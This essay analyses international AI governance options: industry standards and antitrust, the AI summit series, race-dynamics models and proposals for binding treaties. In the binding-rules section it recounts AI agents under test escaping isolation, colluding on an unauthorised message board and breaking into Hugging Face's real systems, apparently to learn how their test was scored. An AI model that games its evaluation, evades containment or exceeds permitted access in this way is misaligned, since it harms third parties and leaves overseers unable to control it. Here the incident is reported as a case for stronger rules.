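Some joint rules carry more antitrust risk than others. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon restricts no one's sales. A common waiting period delays products, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly limits what customers can buy. Both are much closer to the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent. Hassabis wanted his proposed oversight body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if tests revealed major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Coordinating a slowdown may be the body's most useful function for safety, but it is also the hardest to defend in court.

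Government supervision would also help the companies' authority avoid antitrust liability. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix commission rates without breaking antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. By going ahead without oversight, the companies therefore leave their authority without a legal protection, as well as without enforcement powers. Fortune points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority over self-regulatory bodies of this kind, so a similar arrangement for AI would probably need a new law.

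The developers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. It is safer for companies to ask the government jointly for a rule, since US law generally protects competitors who do so. If a legislature then makes the waiting period compulsory, companies can obey it without conspiring.

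### Self-interest and control of the standards

Companies that ask for consistent rules stand to save money, and those that help write the rules may gain an advantage over competitors. Wheeler accepts that companies would save money and considers their concern about divergent oversight legitimate, but he thinks their request is incomplete. Technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be acting, but would not address AI's effects on competition and the public.

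Wheeler would therefore accept the offer with two changes. First, governments and civil society would help write the standards, which would be enforceable, like the international standards on money laundering and bank capital. Second, the standards would also cover companies' conduct in the market. For example, they might require developers to let other companies connect to their models or buy computing power, and to submit to audits of their conduct. Brookings, which published the proposal, receives donations from Google and Meta, though neither company is likely to welcome the duties Wheeler proposes.

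Under the cost formula, governments seem to have some room to bargain with companies. A company that pays €200,000 to comply with each of five separate regimes would save money under any common regime that cost less than €1 million. Even if the common rules cost twice as much as any one existing set, the company would pay €600,000 less. The bargain works only if governments add the new duties before they give up their separate rules, because companies that already have common technical standards have much less reason to accept anything further. It also works less well for frontier developers, who would share the standards with very few competitors and could lose more from a duty to open their models to others than they would save on compliance.

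Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, raised a different objection after the lunch in Évian. He told POLITICO that "owning the standards and enforcing them" would let companies make themselves unassailable outside the United States. He said American companies tend to ask other countries to trust standards that the United States sets and exports. Mensch competes with those companies, so he has his own reasons to oppose American control, but he does identify a weakness in treating standards as simply a coordination problem.

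That picture depends on the standard staying the same after everyone adopts it. AI tests will need to be revised often as models improve, and whoever controls the revisions can choose thresholds, deadlines and approved laboratories that suit its own companies. By then, other countries may have built their laws and public services around the standard and find it expensive to leave. If access to frontier models also depends on following the standard, as Lehane's remarks suggest it might, countries that leave could lose the models too.

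Shared control over revisions would reduce this danger. The ICC prefers international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where no single government decides. But it concedes that standards work is often slow compared with AI development, that some participants use the process to advance their own policy or trade interests, and that smaller companies often take no part. A body led by the United States could probably revise its tests faster, but other countries would have to decide how much control to give up for that speed.

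## The case for summits and voluntary agreement in steps

Supporters of the AI summits want governments and companies to meet regularly, make the promises they are already willing to make and go a little further each time, rather than wait until governments have agreed on standards or on who should control them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) sets out this approach in the most detail. It was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and published a week before the Paris summit. Its 30 contributors include two Google DeepMind employees, several researchers from Chinese institutes and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. Many of them know the summit process first-hand, but some are also judging their own work.

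The Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, published a similar argument in January 2025. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and three colleagues, credited the summit series with progress that no other international forum had achieved. Four of the five also contributed to the Oxford memo, so the two publications are not independent support.

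### How a summit might reduce risk

A summit gives officials and companies a deadline for having something to announce. Velasco and colleagues call this a "forcing function". For example, the companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had to publish them by the Paris summit. Between the two summits, the British AI safety institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI held a conference where companies reported their progress. Velasco and colleagues also believe the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies.

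A deadline reduces risk only if it leads to decisions that people would otherwise have made later or not at all. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credits Bletchley with prompting a US executive order that made some companies report how they trained and tested powerful models, and a G7 draft code of conduct for developers. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised the British government on the summit. But the White House had said in July 2023 that it was preparing an order, and the G7 had started its work in May, before Britain announced the summit. Bletchley may have sped up both, but there is little sign that it changed their content.

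The deadlines also have to come often enough. The gaps between summits have grown from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine between Seoul and Paris and twelve between Paris and New Delhi, and the Geneva summit will follow after sixteen. According to Tanner and colleagues, a United Nations (UN) scientific panel estimated in July 2026 that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it will grow five- to sixteenfold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

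Summits also bring together people who rarely meet. On the second day at Bletchley, British prime minister Rishi Sunak, US vice president Kamala Harris and other leaders held a closed session with the heads of AI companies. They discussed which capabilities make a system dangerous and how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement. Cuéllar considers the trust participants built around the summit arguably as important as the commitments. Dennis and colleagues think summits are especially useful for engaging China, which regards the G7 and the OECD as Western-led but considers itself a founding member of the summit series. They think the UN is poorly suited to working out detailed technical agreements between major powers.

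If distrust is the main obstacle, a meeting that reassures both governments may be enough. But a government that expects to gain more by racing still has a reason to race, even if relations improve.

The governments that distrust each other also have to attend. Cuéllar writes that China joined a commitment to test models before release, but China signed only the general Bletchley Declaration. Velasco and colleagues explain that a smaller group of leaders, which did not include China, agreed on an additional statement about testing the next day. The closed session therefore built trust mainly between allies. Access to chief executives has also become more common since then. They had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, and in July 2026 several joined heads of state on a new commission linked to the UN's telecommunications agency.

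Some also hope that a shared scientific account will bring governments' views of the risks closer together. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published a week before Bletchley, raised the possibility of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Critics find the IPCC slow, and its findings are not binding, but a similar body could help governments that know little about AI. At Bletchley, governments backed an expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) cautions that AI changes faster than the climate does, and recommends a less formal process with more frequent updates.

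Evidence that a model is dangerous may make a government less willing to race, but evidence that the same model is powerful could make a lead in AI look more valuable. A scientific report therefore reduces risk only if governments believe it and become more cautious as a result. It also has to arrive in time, and the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

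Competitors and journalists can check whether companies keep public promises. According to Brookings, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul were less specific than the promises the White House had obtained from companies in 2023. Those included red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and watermarks for AI-generated content. But the Seoul commitments added a requirement that companies set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk "intolerable", and promise not to deploy a model that exceeded them.

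Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework by the deadline. It is harder to tell whether the company has kept to its own threshold, because it chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides which results to publish. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a Brookings discussion in July 2026 said outsiders still saw little of how frontier developers manage risks internally.

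A promise can make AI safer only if outsiders can recognise a breach and the company faces consequences for it, such as losing customers or stricter regulation. Dennis and colleagues want companies to report on their frameworks at each summit, so that the public can compare what they promised with what they did. They think keeping existing promises in place may matter more than strengthening them, since asking for too much too quickly could drive participants away.

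Finally, governments can turn voluntary promises into law. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models builds on commitments from the summits. When lawmakers require what companies already do, they have some evidence that it is workable. Companies that have kept a promise may also welcome a law that puts the same burden on their competitors.

This can work only if the governments with power over the leading developers legislate. In 2024, just after California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models, Brookings thought that political developments in the United States would influence whether the summit commitments became binding. Promises can also make legislation less likely if politicians treat them as a substitute. The US administration's industry accord of September 2026 could have that effect.

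### The Oxford recommendations and the plans for Geneva

Velasco and colleagues mainly recommend that the summit series keep its focus on "advanced AI", by which they mean systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones available. They propose two tracks. In the core track, the leading AI countries and companies would deal with the governance and safety of these systems. They suggest the EU and 15 countries, including the United States and China, as possible members. In the broader track, more countries would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public.

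They compare options for five design elements and make a recommendation for each. A sixth recommendation covers relations with other bodies. The table compares all six recommendations with what the Swiss government has announced for Geneva.

| | Options considered | Recommendation | Geneva 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bids; rotation between regions; joint hosts | Regions take turns, and core countries in each region bid, two years ahead | Switzerland volunteered two years ahead |
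| Secretariat | Host's staff; small continuing team plus host's staff; independent office | Small continuing team plus host's staff | Swiss federal departments, coordinated by the government's delegate |
| Participants | Host's choice; fixed membership; core group plus guests; all countries | Core track and broader track | Governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society; no core track announced |
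| Agenda | Host alone; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts; steering committee | Successive hosts and core countries plan several years ahead; host sets the broader track | Swiss government set two priorities after consultations |
| Frequency | Yearly with working groups; every six months; yearly with an interim meeting | Yearly with an interim meeting of ministers and experts | Sixteen months after New Delhi, with open preparatory events |
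| Other bodies | None compared | Regular contact with the UN and the AI safety institutes | Alongside a UN summit; no role announced for the safety institutes |

Switzerland's plans for the 2027 summit come closest to the recommendations on advance notice and contact between hosts. In June 2025, the government announced its interest in hosting (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It then worked closely with India on the preparations (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Parmelin also said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host (Swissinfo, 2026). These contacts resemble the "troika" that Velasco and colleagues recommend, in which the previous, current and next hosts plan together, but they are informal.

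Dennis and colleagues suggest 15 countries for the core track, and only core countries could bid to host a summit. Switzerland is not among them, so Geneva might not have been eligible under their rules. But they also want neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend, which makes Switzerland an obvious choice. They suggest that a leading AI country could co-host each summit with another country, which would partly resolve this conflict.

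The AI summits' lack of a permanent team matters most for following up on promises. Countries usually set up an organisation by treaty and give it a secretariat, which then convenes the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without one, so each host has to find out what its predecessors agreed and whether anyone acted on it. A small team could keep a public list of commitments and ask companies for evidence before each summit, even without any power to penalise them.

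The summit will take place alongside the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. This makes contact with the UN easier to arrange.

Geneva may also differ from the Oxford proposal in its subject. Ambassador Thomas Schneider, who helps to lead Swiss international digital policy, said in February 2026 that Switzerland had not yet decided on a focus (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 written submissions from that spring, though the contributors were not a representative sample. They were frustrated with declarations and wanted reusable tools, such as audit templates, and a way to follow up after the summit. The most prominent topics were trustworthy digital infrastructure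 and the effects of AI on security, humanitarian law and human rights. Some who made submissions asked for safety evaluations that work across borders, but frontier AI was not a main theme.

The priorities the government chose in August, prosperity and safe use, could include frontier safety but do not guarantee it. The Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey warned in November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*).

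### The limits that supporters accept

Velasco and colleagues state that the summit series has no decision-making authority. It is a forum where countries and companies talk and may develop shared norms. Chatham House saw this as part of a wider trade-off, in which it is harder to get countries to join rules with strong enforcement.

Each host can also change the agenda. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities, and that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI safety that later ones might lack. A stronger secretariat and an agreed plan would make the series more consistent, but governments would have to give up some control. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it, so too many rules could weaken the political support the series depends on.

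The calendar of international meetings has become more crowded since the Oxford memo. Between mid-June and late July 2026, governments attended events including the G7 summit, an American-led meeting on AI supply chains, the first UN dialogue on AI governance and a Chinese conference in Shanghai. Ministers and technical experts cannot prepare thoroughly for all of them, and poorer countries have the fewest people to send. A deadline also puts less pressure on a company that can make its announcement at the least demanding of several events.

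### The dispute over the agenda

Participants at Bletchley already disagreed about which risks to cover. Cuéllar reports that some urged the others not to neglect bias, disinformation and job losses in favour of catastrophic risks that seemed more abstract. A year later, Brookings thought the success of the summit process depended on staying focused on safety.

Critics say Paris and New Delhi lost that focus. RUSI accused the Paris summit of "boosterism", or uncritical promotion of AI. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* criticised the summit's seven working groups for covering almost every major AI issue. Nicolas Miailhe, who also contributed to the Oxford memo, told the newsletter he feared a "dilution of what was started at Bletchley". Lucia Velasco doubted that an AI superpower would have any incentive to discuss national security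 with countries far behind it in AI.

Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser in New Delhi, replied that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive" and still included the safety of frontier models. A working group led by Brazil and Japan was preparing a shared collection of tools for testing AI. But Singh also said the conversation had moved on since Bletchley, and that "the worst has not come true".

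That is a weak reason to give safety less attention, because the summits are meant to prevent harm before it happens. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One expert at the Brookings discussion that month said the breach made the lack of insight into developers' safety practices more alarming.

The hosts' better argument for a wider agenda is that a narrow one leaves some countries out. Niki Iliadis of the research organisation The Future Society told Transformer that AI safety advocates had historically failed to include the Global South. Dennis and colleagues shared the worry about losing focus, but they also expected a wider agenda to bring in emerging AI powers such as India. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in consultations for the UN dialogue to put help with building their own AI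 capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

The value of wider participation depends on the risk. Only the United States and China can currently develop frontier models, so a third country's promise to delay developing one would change little. Many more countries matter if the aim is to respond to cyberattacks that use AI, or to stop criminals from moving to places with weak enforcement. A broad agenda also gives more countries a reason to host summits. India, for example, might not have organised a summit only about frontier models, which it does not build.

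Two tracks would serve both aims, but the core countries would have to agree to meet this way, and the host would have to accept that others control the track that attracts the most powerful participants. Neither New Delhi nor Geneva has adopted the model. Until a host does, leaders have to divide their time between frontier safety and every other topic.

### What a summit can deliver

If supporters are right about how summits work, the Geneva summit could produce useful results without a new treaty. Companies could report on the promises they made in Seoul, and governments could agree on a common format for reporting AI incidents. The Swiss hosts could also give the United Arab Emirates a public list of unfinished commitments. This could all be ready by June 2027 if governments and companies start preparing soon.

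The summit series may also be useful in a crisis. An unnamed governance expert told Transformer that if something bad happened around 2029, governments would be grateful to have one already. This is plausible, since officials who have met before can organise talks faster. But a meeting held every year or so cannot replace a contact point that governments can reach within hours.

The summits can help governments find out where they need common rules, but they were never meant to produce a complete system of international rules. Chatham House expected no regulatory framework from Bletchley, and GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation advised against making Geneva a "universal treaty process". Schneider does not expect any single institution to be enough. He compares AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of separate norms. In his comparison, the rules are more uniform for aircraft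 than for cars because cars are mostly used locally. A summit also cannot make a company hold back a model that a competitor is about to release, or make a government admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

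## The case for binding international rules

Supporters of binding rules think voluntary agreements are weakest where the danger is greatest. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders, so no country can protect itself by regulating only the developers on its own territory.
2. Competition punishes a company or country that is careful alone.
3. Voluntary promises give way under that pressure.
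4. States should therefore accept legal duties, and someone should check that they and their companies fulfil them.

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre made the case in September 2026 with a comparison to the arms industry. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported his argument that the authorities would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The comparison supports government action, but not necessarily a treaty, because a government would normally stop an arms company under its own laws.

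### Harms that cross borders

Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a harm that crosses borders, since an attacker can reach computers in almost any country. A virus designed with the help of AI could also spread worldwide. Bias in a hiring tool, by contrast, harms applicants in the country where an employer uses the tool, and that country's law can deal with it. The argument from cross-border harm therefore supports international duties for some AI risks, but not for AI in general.

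Supporters of binding rules often cite the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that attacked apparently did so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) describes the agents as products that their makers can no longer control. He runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

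Rules on how developers contain dangerous tests might have prevented the break-in. They could require, for example, stronger isolation from the internet or an outside expert's approval before a developer runs hundreds of attacking agents at once. A duty to test models before release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test. A duty to report incidents quickly would have let other developers look for the same weakness in their own tests.

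However, the incident is better evidence for binding rules than for international ones, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States and Congress could have imposed all these duties by itself. International rules would have added more if the agents had attacked a foreign company, or if a developer abroad had been running similar tests under weaker rules.

### Why a careful developer may lose

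*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of a safety race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds a rival's victory. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

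Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The runner-up then expects a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays if:

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader therefore keeps its safety level at or below Δ/e, unless its lead is large enough for it to choose full safety. The figures below are invented.

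| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Extra teams can make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, that gap averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

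According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for supporters of a treaty, because inspections that showed each side how close its rival was, without limiting what either could do, might encourage both to cut back on safety precautions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a common rule might change. In its model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at one company destroys what all three stand to gain. The model treats AI development as a single contest with one winner and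 includes no government that could set a rule.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, the companies lose only a month's interest, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A company acting alone counts only its own third of the danger, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. It also gives up part of its chance at the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3%, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

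| | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The table shows how the model works and is not a forecast. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly slow down.

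The benefit of delay depends on what researchers learn in the meantime. In Gan's calibrated model, a common rule would not slow development at all if safety research made no progress, because delay would only prolong the danger. The model leaves out foreign rivals and what customers would lose from slower progress. It supports a rule that covers all competing companies, but a US law would be enough if those companies were all American.

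Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game cannot show how the board of an AI company would act, but the result suggests that attitudes to risk are not the only cause of unsafe choices.

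Competition does not weaken every kind of safety. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a company that cuts corners bears the risk of a setback itself, so it has its own reasons to be careful. The premise that competition weakens safety is strongest for disasters whose costs fall mostly on others.

### From promises to duties

Whether a company keeps a voluntary promise depends on how much it must give up to do so. A company that delays a model can lose its lead, so companies may promise only what requires little sacrifice.

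Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is weak because it sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. As Gan points out, the companies could keep all their promises and still race.

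Compulsory safety work might not slow AI companies down. In Gan's model, a rule that raised safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. But the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, taking computing power away from their customers. With the same amount of safety research and a coordinated pace of development, the probability would be 4.1%. This suggests that mandatory tests or audits would reduce the risk much more if a bad result could stop development.

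The argument's weakest step is from its premises to its conclusion. A treaty is also a promise, made by governments, and making it legally binding does not by itself remove the incentive to break it. It does not bind countries that stay out, and members can usually withdraw. The argument therefore also has to assume that the countries with leading developers will join and that other members can detect and punish a breach. That assumption looks doubtful at present. At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre.

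In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) accept that voluntary promises are not enough and think rules should ideally be international. But they believe international agreements are years away, so they want Congress to act first. Under their proposal, every frontier model would need a government licence based on an independent audit, and serious violations would carry criminal penalties. Illinois already requires annual outside audits of large AI models. American law would cover most of the leading developers, though not those in China.

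Waiting could also make a treaty harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, including several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could build a frontier model today. If the cost of building one falls, a treaty will have to cover many more countries.

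### The leaders' call of September 2026

Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched an international appeal on 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly began its main week. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders called for three kinds of action:

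- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

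The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for binding measures, but the leaders' text is more cautious and never uses the word "binding". It uses "mandatory" only in the request to companies, and no government promises to make testing compulsory by law. The leaders also do not say what states would have to do after meeting about a crossed threshold.

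There were 22 signatories at the launch. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission:

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (president and prime minister), Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain, Türkiye; European Commission |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore |
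| Middle East | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

By the next day, the number of countries that had joined the appeal had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had still not joined. The appeal remains open to other leaders. British prime minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

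*Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that Norwegian experts were sceptical of Støre's AI appeal. Malcolm Langford, a law professor, says the appeal promises rules but does not set any, since it contains no obligations or sanctions. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, says Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. Støre accepts that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

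The signatories do have some power without them, because the group includes several large markets and could refuse to admit models that had not passed an independent test. Three days after the launch, Aguirre asked for something similar. He wants every country to license AI systems, hold companies liable for harm and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Governments could do all this through national law, although a small country that acted alone might lose access to useful models.

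Two organisers of the UN's July dialogue on AI governance suggested a more gradual approach. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister support independent tests against agreed thresholds before release. They also ask the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing principles and standards. Most of these are voluntary, so governments could use the baseline to decide what to put into law but would not be obliged to legislate.

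The main follow-up so far came on 9 November, when President Macron hosted about 50 participants in person and by video. The resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions the September appeal and commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had also signed the September appeal.

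Unlike the September appeal, the Paris Call has companies among its signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and six others promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA called it weak.

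Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to explore closer cooperation on AI, including sharing best practices in testing and discussing how to make international rules more compatible. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Seven weeks after the September appeal, those who launched it had brought more companies and some new partners into the discussion, but neither agreement had created a legal duty.

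### Designs for a binding agreement

Researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements that would go further. CeSIA helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that are never acceptable. They gave examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing systems to copy themselves without human approval, but left the final list to governments.

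Red lines could attract wide support because they leave most AI development alone. Some would be much easier to apply than others. A government can forbid its armed forces to let software launch nuclear weapons. A ban on models copying themselves would be harder to apply, because a developer may not know that a model can do so until after training it. The rule would therefore need to state which tests developers must run and when they must stop development.

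Another type of treaty would apply only to the most powerful models. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose strict oversight for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The maker of the hiring tool would have no duties under the treaty unless it trained a model above the threshold.

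A computing threshold lets developers know before training whether the rules will apply. Beier and MacCarthy criticise such thresholds as arbitrary because they do not measure actual risk. They also go out of date. If developers learn to build the same model with a tenth of the computing power, it may fall below the threshold. The September appeal refers instead to capability thresholds, which relate more directly to the danger. But developers can measure a capability reliably only once the model exists, and by then the model may already be unsafe to test.

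The most restrictive proposals would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one such proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban some AI research and track advanced chips. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

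Of all these proposals, a halt comes closest to the common rule that reduces risk most in Gan's model. It would also give a country that cheated the greatest advantage, because its rivals would have stopped. It therefore depends most on reliable checks of chips, data centres and research.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a way to deal with countries that refuse to accept international rules. A new international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies or models. To qualify, a country would have to adopt and enforce minimum safety rules for its developers. Certified countries would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

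| Proposal | Who would have duties | Main duty | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines call | States, and through them developers and users | Never cross agreed limits | Left to governments |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Developers above a computing threshold | Pass audits and pause if told to | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | States, developers, researchers and owners of advanced chips | Stop work towards superintelligence | Members, by tracking chips and research |
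| Trager and colleagues | States, and through them their developers | Adopt and enforce minimum rules | A new international organisation |

Certification is the only one of the four designs built mainly around trade. In the earlier payoff table, a country gained one point by racing while the other was careful. If certification made the racing country lose more than one point in trade, it would no longer gain by racing. But this works only if the certified countries have large enough markets and ban AI products from uncertified countries even when the ban hurts them. It would be expensive for Europe, for example, to ban American AI products if the United States had no certificate.

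### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have already drawn up one binding agreement on AI, though it has a different purpose from these proposals. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* in May 2024. It opened for signature that September, including to countries outside Europe. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, then under President Biden, were among the first to sign.

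States that ratify the convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to all three, give people effective ways to complain about violations and provide independent oversight. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban, but the convention does not name any such uses. A hiring tool used by a public authority would clearly fall within its scope.

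The convention's duties are weaker for private companies. Each state can either apply the obligations to them directly or address their risks through other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore cover a test that spilled over into another company's systems, but it has no specific rules on containing dangerous models.

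Countries that join the convention must report to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss problems but cannot fine a state or stop a model's release. They can leave at a few months' notice. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. A government can usually sign with one decision, but ratification often requires a vote in parliament and changes to national law.

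## The case against a single global strategy

A year after the United States signed the Council of Europe convention, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Free-market think tanks, some legal scholars and a few other governments also oppose common rules. Some opponents reject any international authority over AI, while others only doubt that every country should have the same law.

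### The US government's position

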